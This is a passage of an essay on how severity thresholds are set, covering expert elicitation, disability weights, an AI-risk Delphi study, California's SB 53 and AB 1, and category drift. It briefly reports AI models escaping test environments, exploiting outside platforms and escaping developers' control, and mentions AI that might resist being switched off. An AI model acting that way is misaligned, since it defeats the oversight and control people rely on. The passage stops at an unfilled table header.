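The three psychiatrists rated each reply once, and the researchers measured how much their ratings differed. Elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts for their judgments and how uncertain they are, offers other ways to handle disagreement. The organisers can let experts explain their judgments and reconsider them, give more weight to experts who do well on a test, or ask simpler questions that more people can answer.

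### Delphi rounds, test questions and paired comparisons

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and anyone may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and revision removes disagreements that arose because someone misread a definition. But if the answers converge, it can be hard to tell whether experts learned from one another or gave in to the majority.

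Roger Cooke's method tests how well experts judge uncertainty by asking them questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer will fall below the low estimate 5 percent of the time and above the high estimate 5 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, it will fall equally often on either side of the middle estimate.

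Suppose there are 20 test questions, so about two true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges. One expert has one answer below the range and two above it, while another has five below and six above. The calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. If the remaining answers fall almost evenly on either side of the middle estimates, the score is about 0.83 for the first expert and 0.00001 for the second. The organisers multiply this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well just by giving extremely wide ones. The second expert's views would get almost no weight, however narrow the ranges.

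Testing experts settles whose estimates to use without requiring anyone to change their mind, but the test questions must have right answers. An organiser can test doctors on how many patients with a disease lose their sight, but not on how bad it is to be blind.

Paired comparison suits that second kind of question better. Researchers describe two people with different conditions and ask which is healthier, which most respondents can answer without putting a number on either condition. The researchers then calculate the numbers from how often people disagree. The usual statistical model assumes that everyone perceives the same underlying severity with some random error, so a lopsided vote implies a large difference. If 69 percent of respondents call person A healthier than person B, the two conditions are half a unit apart, and if 84 percent do, they are one unit apart. If A is half a unit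 healthier than B, and B is half a unit healthier than C, the model predicts that 84 percent will choose A over C.

The amount of disagreement between respondents is used to estimate how far apart two conditions are in severity. A 50–50 vote therefore gives both conditions the same severity, whether everyone found the choice difficult or half the respondents were certain of one answer and half of the other. As a result, a deep conflict over values could be mistaken for agreement that the conditions are equally severe.

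### Disability weights before and after 2010

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people worldwide lose to each disease. It relies on disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year.

The disability weights published in 1996 came from a panel of ten health experts who evaluated 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The experts came mostly from rich countries, according to a critique, *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*. They valued 22 conditions directly and placed the rest by analogy. They used the person trade-off, which included questions comparing the value of extending the lives of healthy people with that of extending the lives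 of people with a disability (*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). Some critics objected to such questions on ethical grounds.

For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed the public: 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people through an open website. Respondents compared random pairs from 220 health states, which the researchers had described in plain language with the help of disease experts. To place the results on the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers also asked some web respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. If people think that preventing 5,000 cases of a condition does as much for health as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight is 0.2.

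The new weights correlated with the old ones at 0.70. The two sets agreed fairly well on moderate and severe conditions, but many mild conditions now had significantly lower weights. Burton, Ramke and colleagues (2021) report in *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* that the weight for blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195, which made cataract seem less important. A health ministry that ranked diseases by these figures might have moved cataract surgery down its list, even though no fewer people were blind and the operation worked as well as before.

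Salomon and colleagues changed the question as well as the respondents, so their results do not necessarily show that the experts had exaggerated. They told people to judge health alone, whereas the 1996 weights had not clearly separated health from wellbeing. Many people would call a blind person healthy while agreeing that someone who goes blind can lose their job or independence. That distinction may explain as much of the fall in the weight for blindness as the public's views do. Some of the new respondents were also not typical members of the public, because the researchers advertised the web survey in scientific journals and at scientific meetings.

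Salomon and colleagues also concluded that people in very different cultures judge health losses in much the same way. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the pooled results include each survey's own answers. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee agreement about a threshold. If every weight in one country were half the weight in another, the correlation would be perfect, but far fewer conditions would exceed a threshold of 0.2 in the first country. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise in a poor part of Cape Town in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*. According to the critique of the 2010 weights, the Cape Town weights differed significantly from them.

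The wording of a health state's description can affect its severity rating more than the choice of respondents. In the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, complete hearing loss had a disability weight of 0.033, lower than many people would expect. After researchers reworded the description for the 2013 edition, the weight rose more than sixfold, to 0.215. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* put it at 0.669 in a Korean survey. The 2013 edition also added 30,660 respondents from four European countries, roughly doubling the sample, but the weights changed little overall. For health states in both editions, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992 (*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*).

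Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, discuss a Chinese survey of 468,541 people in which respondents rated complete hearing loss as less bad than severe or profound loss, although it was clearly described as worse. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct errors that arise when a description misleads people about the condition.

Salomon and colleagues set out the case for asking each of three groups. Health professionals know many conditions and can compare them. The public has a democratic claim to be asked when the weights will guide public policy. People with a condition know it best, but usually can't compare it with many others. Salomon and colleagues also warn that people who have adapted to a condition may underestimate their loss of health. That assumes an outsider's estimate is closer to the truth, which many of the people with spinal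 muscular atrophy who reported good health would dispute.

### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the Delphi method to AI. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

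For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points showed how probable they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. One expert, for example, gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average severity is 3.3. Everyone did this twice, once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. In later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments and summaries of those comments.

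The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
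| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic efforts, all 24 stayed at or above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so some experts may have pictured a few company policies and others a new body of law. This makes the difference between the two scenarios hard to interpret.

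Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They also say that the figures summarise what experts believe, and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10 percent line. The figures are therefore a weaker reason for action than reliable frequencies, such as the failure rate of a valve, would be.

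The probabilities also cannot be combined as if the risks were independent, because some of the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a single disaster might appear twice. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, but the experts did not estimate this combined chance.

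### Where the experts disagreed

The published figures are averages, which can hide very different opinions. An average of 10 percent could mean that every expert thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, or that one in ten is certain of it and the rest think it impossible. Likewise, the average severity is 3 both for an expert who is sure of substantial harm and for one who splits the points equally between negligible and catastrophic harm. A regulator would probably want to respond differently to these two forecasts.

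Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most about the extremes. Most experts' average severity estimates were close to "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, AI systems with goals of their own, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues describe these as "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves".

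The question about AI welfare also shows how a scale can create disagreement. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column for human rights. Some experts rated possible suffering by machines, and others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that machines suffer. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

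The study's consensus figures are about a separate question, who is vulnerable. Experts rated how exposed and sensitive seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the cases with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). These ratings don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Two experts can agree that a cyberattack would hit the public hardest while one expects 10 deaths and the other a million.

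Part of the gap between 81 and 14 percent also follows from the definition of consensus. It required at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to equal it (the second figure is 50 percent in the supplement). The second condition is much easier to meet at the top of the five-point scale, because a median of 5 means that more than half the ratings are already 5, whereas the median can be 3 even if almost no one chose 3.

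Experts' comments show that the Delphi method changed some minds and not others. One expert raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to failures involving several AI agents from minimal to high after learning about students' private data from what others had written. Another understood what the majority meant but rejected their idea of responsibility. This expert continued to rate governments "minimally responsible" for dealing with AI-enabled fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court.

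The researchers also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity, perhaps because experts were thinking of harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, or of problems in the news. If the first explanation is right, a regulator who acted only on severity scores would neglect a risk that many experts consider serious.

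### How the scale defined catastrophe

Much depends on the anchors for each level. Saeri and colleagues adapted theirs from two existing scales, one of them by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These are three of the ten columns:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
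| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

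At first the financial column had no gap, and a catastrophe began at $10 billion. The researchers tested the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low, because some risks, such as cybercrime, already did more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which is also closer to the figures used in research on global catastrophes, but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. They didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap because they thought it would make the survey too demanding.

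The severity scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. One participant asked where to put them, and experts may have made different choices. Someone who expected a $50 billion loss and rounded up would have assigned a higher probability to catastrophe than someone with the same forecast who rounded down.

The reason for the change is also debatable. If a harm already costs more than $10 billion a year, that could mean that $10 billion is not catastrophic, or that a catastrophe is already happening and people have got used to it. Raising the threshold makes sense for a study about priorities, because a scale on which everything was catastrophic would be useless for ranking risks. It would make less sense for a law, since legislators could keep raising the threshold as the damage grew.

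Several experts also seem to have read $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year. One wrote that financial scams using AI already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". A catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain on that reading, but very unlikely if the threshold requires a single disaster costing $100 billion. Two experts with identical forecasts could therefore give answers close to 100 and close to 0, and the study would average them.

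Gains and losses raised a similar problem. A participant pointed out that if one million software engineers who each earned $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, their lost wages would total $100 billion. That would be catastrophic on this scale even if AI had made most people better off. Whoever writes the scale has to decide whether to subtract the benefits, since no forecast can settle that question.

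Saeri and colleagues doubt that their anchors at each level are equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The lower "severe" level includes both an accident that kills 100 people and the overthrow of a country's democracy. The ratio of money to deaths also changes between levels. The severe level starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Before the pilot, that last figure would have been $10,000.

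### Placing SB 53's limits on the scale

California's SB 53 applies "catastrophic" to much smaller disasters, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. On the Delphi scale, 50 deaths is "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties, while $1 billion is "severe", which covers $100 million to $10 billion in property damage or financial loss. The law attaches the same duties to either threshold, but the scale puts them one level apart.

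Legislators would have to lower the property figure to $100 million or less to bring both limits to "substantial", or restore the earlier casualty figure of 100 to bring both to "severe". Halving the casualty figure to 50 moved that limit down a level without changing the level of the property limit.

The mismatch is greater for injuries. If an incident seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody, it would pass SB 53's limit. On the scale, severe injuries without loss of life are only "minor". ("Casualties" often includes the injured, so an expert could also have called this "substantial".)

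The law's valuation may still be easier to defend than the scale's, since its figures imply $20 million per casualty, against $1 million at the bottom of the scale's severe level. OpenAI's framework shows the same pattern. Thousands of deaths would be "severe" on the scale, but hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be "catastrophic". In both cases, the people who chose the limits tolerated a higher level of financial damage than of death, at least as this scale measures them.

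The comparison also shows why nobody should quote the Delphi results as the probability of a catastrophe under California's definition. The study's minimum is 20,000 times the law's for deaths and 100 times the law's for property damage, which would make its figures too low for California's purposes. But SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct by a model, while the experts could count five years of accumulated harm from almost any cause. That would make the figures too high, and there is no simple way to convert them to fit California's definition.

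### Who counts as an expert

Participants in the Delphi study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. That is a reasonable test of knowledge, but it excludes many people who build AI and have never worked on its dangers. They may be less worried than the participants, perhaps because people who aren't worried choose other work.

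*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among experts in industry. Changing who is on an expert panel could therefore change its verdict considerably.

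Field found that experts fell into two clusters. Those in one tended to see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and those in the other as a potential agent that might resist. Yet 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so even among those who thought the danger was overstated, many didn't dismiss it.

Experts who knew less about safety research tended to be less concerned. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Familiarity with this idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. Reading a short article about AI, in most cases one that warned of its dangers, also barely changed respondents'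 opinions. These results are weak support for Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, and people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

Both studies probably attracted people with an interest in the subject. About 10 percent of those Field contacted took part, and most of the very small group of safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 invitations, of which 163 (20 percent) led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form. They then chose which risks to rate, and someone who has spent years on one danger may well think it worse than most people do. About 79 percent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked at a leading AI company.

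Professional forecasters might correct for some of this. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent typical of the Delphi study's worst risks. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, not one million, so the definition accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

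The paper also says its results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is weak reassurance, since 2 percent and 20 percent would also agree by that standard. The platform question it cites was about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is again a different event.

Cooke's method is a fairer way to compare the two groups. Organisers could ask specialists and forecasters the same questions about the coming year, such as how many people will die in AI incidents recorded in a public database, and give more weight to whoever does better. Saeri and colleagues did not test their experts this way, and gave all their answers equal weight. A test would at least identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, though someone who predicts ordinary incidents well may have no special insight into an unprecedented disaster.

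### What more evidence could settle

Clearer questions could resolve some of these disagreements without new evidence. A survey can state whether losses are annual or cumulative, whether to subtract benefits, and how to classify a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. Disability weights for hearing loss suggest this is worth doing, since a better description changed the weights far more than most new surveys do.

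Other disagreements are about facts. Trials can measure how much a model helps a novice attacker, and incident records can show how often agents escape their developers' control. Saeri and colleagues classify most disagreement about vulnerability as factual. Evidence about catastrophes is harder to get because there are no past cases to calculate a rate from, and the most decisive evidence would come only after a catastrophe had happened.

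Facts can remain in dispute even after an incident. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently, partly because they have incomplete information. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates incidents on ten kinds of harm very like those in the Delphi study, contained 1,498 incidents by June 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's ratings as rankings, which avoids the arbitrary assumption that the step from minor to substantial is as large as the step from severe to catastrophic. But if two curators rank the same incident differently, resolving the disagreement still requires finding out what happened.

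Evidence helps least with questions such as how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, or whether a company that supplies computing power is responsible for what others do with it. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning it is about what people ought to do. Another round of questioning might help experts understand each other's positions. Any agreement it produced would show what this group was willing to accept, and a different group might accept something else.

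It would therefore make sense to ask different people different questions. AI specialists and forecasters could estimate the chance of events that anyone can later check, such as a single incident in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths. Members of the public could compare descriptions of such events and say which is worse, much as they compared illnesses for the disability weights. The organisers should publish how the votes divided as well as the resulting scores. A legislator needs to know whether people find it hard to say which is worse, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or whether half are sure that the deaths are worse and half are sure that they aren't.

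## When seriousness changes after the threshold is set

A threshold that everyone accepted when it was written can later stop working as intended. People may learn more about a past event, a condition may become easier to live with, the people applying the threshold may start to judge differently, or the public may tolerate less harm than before. These changes look alike because each moves a case from one side of the threshold to the other. But they need different responses, and only a change in public tolerance is clearly a reason to rewrite the threshold.

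| What changed | Example | What needs revising |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the event | The Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | The rating of that event |
| The condition | Spinal muscular atrophy after new drugs | The entry for that condition |
| The judges' standard | Students classifying dots; engineers before the Challenger disaster | The judges' training, or the wording they apply |
| Public tolerance | California's Assembly Bill 1, 2026 | The threshold |

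### Learning more about the same event

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. After an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4. It raised the rating to 5 on March 18 and on April 12 to 7, which only Chernobyl had received before.

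The scale stayed the same throughout. An accident reaches level 7 if it releases radioactivity equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. By April, one Japanese agency estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels and another at 630,000. The estimates differed greatly, but both were far above the level 7 threshold. Most of the release had happened in March, before anyone could measure it properly.

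The regulator also went from rating three damaged reactors separately in March, each at level 5, to treating them as one accident in April. Each level on the scale is ten times the one below, so combining three equal events raises the rating by only about half a level (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48). This explains little of the jump from 5 to 7.

The late rating did less harm than it might have because the evacuation didn't depend on it. The government ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave by the evening of March 12, when the rating was no higher than 4. If the order had required a confirmed level 7, it would have come a month late. The scale's manual warns against using it to direct an emergency response.

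This kind of change is the easiest to plan for, because a law can require an early report based on whatever is known, let the reporter correct it later, and tie urgent action to something people can observe at once. SB 53 allows corrections, but most of its categories require no report until harm is confirmed, and that sort of fact took a month to establish at Fukushima.

### When a condition becomes less serious

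Without treatment, most babies with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy died or needed permanent help with breathing before they were two. American regulators approved the first drug for the disease, nusinersen, in December 2016, and a gene therapy in 2019. In the NURTURE trial, doctors gave nusinersen to 25 babies who had the gene variants but no symptoms yet. At an average age of nearly three, all were alive, none was permanently on a ventilator, and 22 could walk unaided. The trial had no comparison group, and some of the babies would probably have developed a milder form, but untreated babies with type 1 never learn to sit.

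A good treatment makes a disease less serious, but it can move the disease towards the threshold for one testing programme and away from it for another. In 2018 the US government added spinal muscular atrophy to its recommended tests for newborns because the drugs work best before symptoms appear. The same drugs are a reason to hesitate over testing embryos for the disease, since parents have less to avoid.

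The UK's regulator has nonetheless kept both spinal muscular atrophy and cystic fibrosis on its list of conditions approved for embryo testing. That is defensible because the gene therapy launched in the United States at about $2.1 million, many countries can't afford it, and no drug restores the nerve cells a child has already lost.

A new treatment can also make a disease less serious for only some patients, so a list with a single entry for the disease won't fit everyone who has it. A three-drug combination for cystic fibrosis, approved in the United States in 2019, raised patients' lung function in its main trial by about 14 percentage points compared with a placebo. It suits roughly nine in ten patients. The rest have gene variants that the drugs don't act on, and their disease is as serious as it was before.

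Whether a new drug changes a classification also depends on the rule's wording. The scale of Lazarin and colleagues rates diseases as if untreated, so these drugs change nothing. The framework of Kleiderman and colleagues considers access to treatment, so the drugs could change a great deal in a rich country and very little in a poor one. It would help if every entry on such a list included a date and the treatment it assumes. Reviewers could then see which entries a new drug had made outdated and revise them without changing the definition of "serious".

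### Widening a category as its examples grow rare

People can also change their standard without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, dots from the blue half of the range made up 50 percent of the total throughout. For the other group, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots, from 50 percent to 6 percent. By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

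The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. It remained when they told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they reduced the share suddenly instead of gradually. By the paper's statistical measure, asking students to be consistent didn't reduce the shift on its own, while offering others $10 bonuses for being among the five most consistent reduced it but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers instead raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, students narrowed the category and called fewer dots blue.

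In the experiment most relevant to seriousness, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching.

In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the same design with 138 students in Germany, who judged whether statements about a person described a mental illness. As clear cases became rare, the students' idea of mental illness widened, but the effect was small, and the study had only about a 65 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

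The students had no definition to apply, so the results are a warning about thresholds that use undefined words such as "serious" and "material", and apply much less to thresholds that count casualties. Levari and colleagues also point out that some categories ought to shift. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist who finds few tumours shouldn't start calling healthy tissue a tumour. A hospital deciding which patients to treat first can reasonably judge severity relative to the others waiting. Deciding which incidents are serious enough to report is more like the radiologist's task, because the regulator wants to compare this year's total with last year's.

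### Why experts may drift the other way

Older research found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

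The difference seems to depend largely on feedback. Someone who usually says "no" and keeps being told this is correct learns that targets are rare, and starts to say "no" in doubtful cases too. Without feedback, they may wonder whether they are saying "no" too often.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested this on medical professionals and novices, who judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 percent. When participants learned after each image whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted much. So the widening that Levari and colleagues found is less dependable in tasks like this one, where there is a right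 answer and people have some training. Expertise may also matter in other ways. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported more fractures when fractures were common and novices reported more when they were rare, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a real case of a narrowing category in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that the ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights brought more damage, some of it outside the range they had seen before. Each time, they analysed it, found a reason why the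 joint would hold, and widened the range they considered normal. On January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and wrote down their reasons. Each step was small and started from the previous one, so no one had to decide to ignore a danger. The night before the launch, some engineers argued against launching in the cold, but by then eroded rings had been documented as acceptable for years.

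The experiments may explain why the engineers gradually came to tolerate damaged rings. In the dot experiments, people narrowed a category as examples of it became more common, and damaged rings were becoming more common. The engineers also had misleading feedback, since all 24 earlier missions had come home. A safe landing showed that the joint hadn't failed that time, but it was easy to take as proof that the damage wasn't serious.

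AI developers get similar feedback when they release a model and no catastrophe follows, but staff who review worrying conversations seldom learn what the user went on to do. Nobody has tested whether the laboratory results carry over to these settings. If they do, a company's release decisions would tend to become more lenient over time, while its conversation reviewers might hold steady or grow stricter. The Delphi study's organisers did something similar to the shuttle engineers, but openly, when they raised the financial anchor for "catastrophic" because losses from cybercrime already exceeded it.

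### California's proposal to go from 50 to one

On December 7, 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in 2025, when the threshold fell from 100 to 50.

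The bill would change much more than the number. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's website summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to report the kinds of loss of control that companies disclosed over the summer. They would have 24 hours to do so, down from 15 days under SB 53, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, down from 24. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. The state would place its own evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, and could issue emergency orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk and would lower the computing threshold for covered models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

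Bauer-Kahan's main reason is that "models move faster than we expected". Her summary also says that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that the public has therefore depended on what companies chose to disclose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and told CalMatters that the risks have become "so much more tangible" since 2024.

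These are good reasons for the wider reporting duty, but they don't explain why the number should be one. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen below even a threshold of one, and the bill would cover such an incident only through its separate provisions on loss of control. The reasons are also mostly about likelihood. If disasters have become more likely, the natural response would be to act at a lower probability, since 50 deaths are no worse than they were before. But SB 53 contains no figure for probability, so the easiest way for legislators to make the law stricter is to change the figure for harm.

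A threshold of one also distinguishes less well between models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has 500 million users and that each year its chance of contributing to a serious injury in a way the law covers is one in 100 million per user. The expected number of injuries is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or more than 99 percent. Almost any popular model would then pose a "catastrophic risk", while the chance of more than 50 casualties in one incident might range from negligible to alarming. This hardly matters if the only consequence is a report or a paragraph in a safety plan, but it matters more if the same definition determines whether a company may release a model, because a test that nearly every model fails can't help anyone choose between them. Legislators could avoid this by using one figure for reporting and another for release.

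Other objections concern who should regulate and whom the rules would favour. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years, which could conflict with parts of the bill. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, expects critics to say that it protects the leading companies from competition. He replies that its restrictions apply to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. He also thinks the bill's text has technical problems that need fixing. The Legislature can take up the bill in January 2027.

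### From the 2024 veto to the 2026 proposals

California could have adopted a stricter law two years earlier. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it set its threshold for harm at mass casualties or $500 million in damage (Mowshowitz, *Guide to SB 1047*). Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

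In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't account for whether a system was used in a risky setting and wasn't based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He didn't object to the level of harm, and he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

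In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, included mandatory safety standards, independent testing, broader incident reporting and emergency powers to shut down models. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) notes that the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom has said the veto was "the right decision at the time".

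His veto message allows a partial check of that claim. He had asked for empirical evidence, and the incidents of 2026 supply some, so on this point his change of mind meets the condition he set. But AB 1, which builds on his administration's proposals, still selects developers by computing power and spending. If overlooking small models was a good reason to veto SB 1047, the same objection applies to AB 1. Politics may explain part of both decisions, because the industry fought the 2024 bill hard and public trust in AI has fallen since.

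The threshold for property damage also doubled, from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53, with no sign that Californians became more relaxed about AI in that year. These thresholds therefore don't simply follow public tolerance. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

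### How AI companies have revised their own thresholds

AI companies revise their frameworks more often than legislatures revise laws. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
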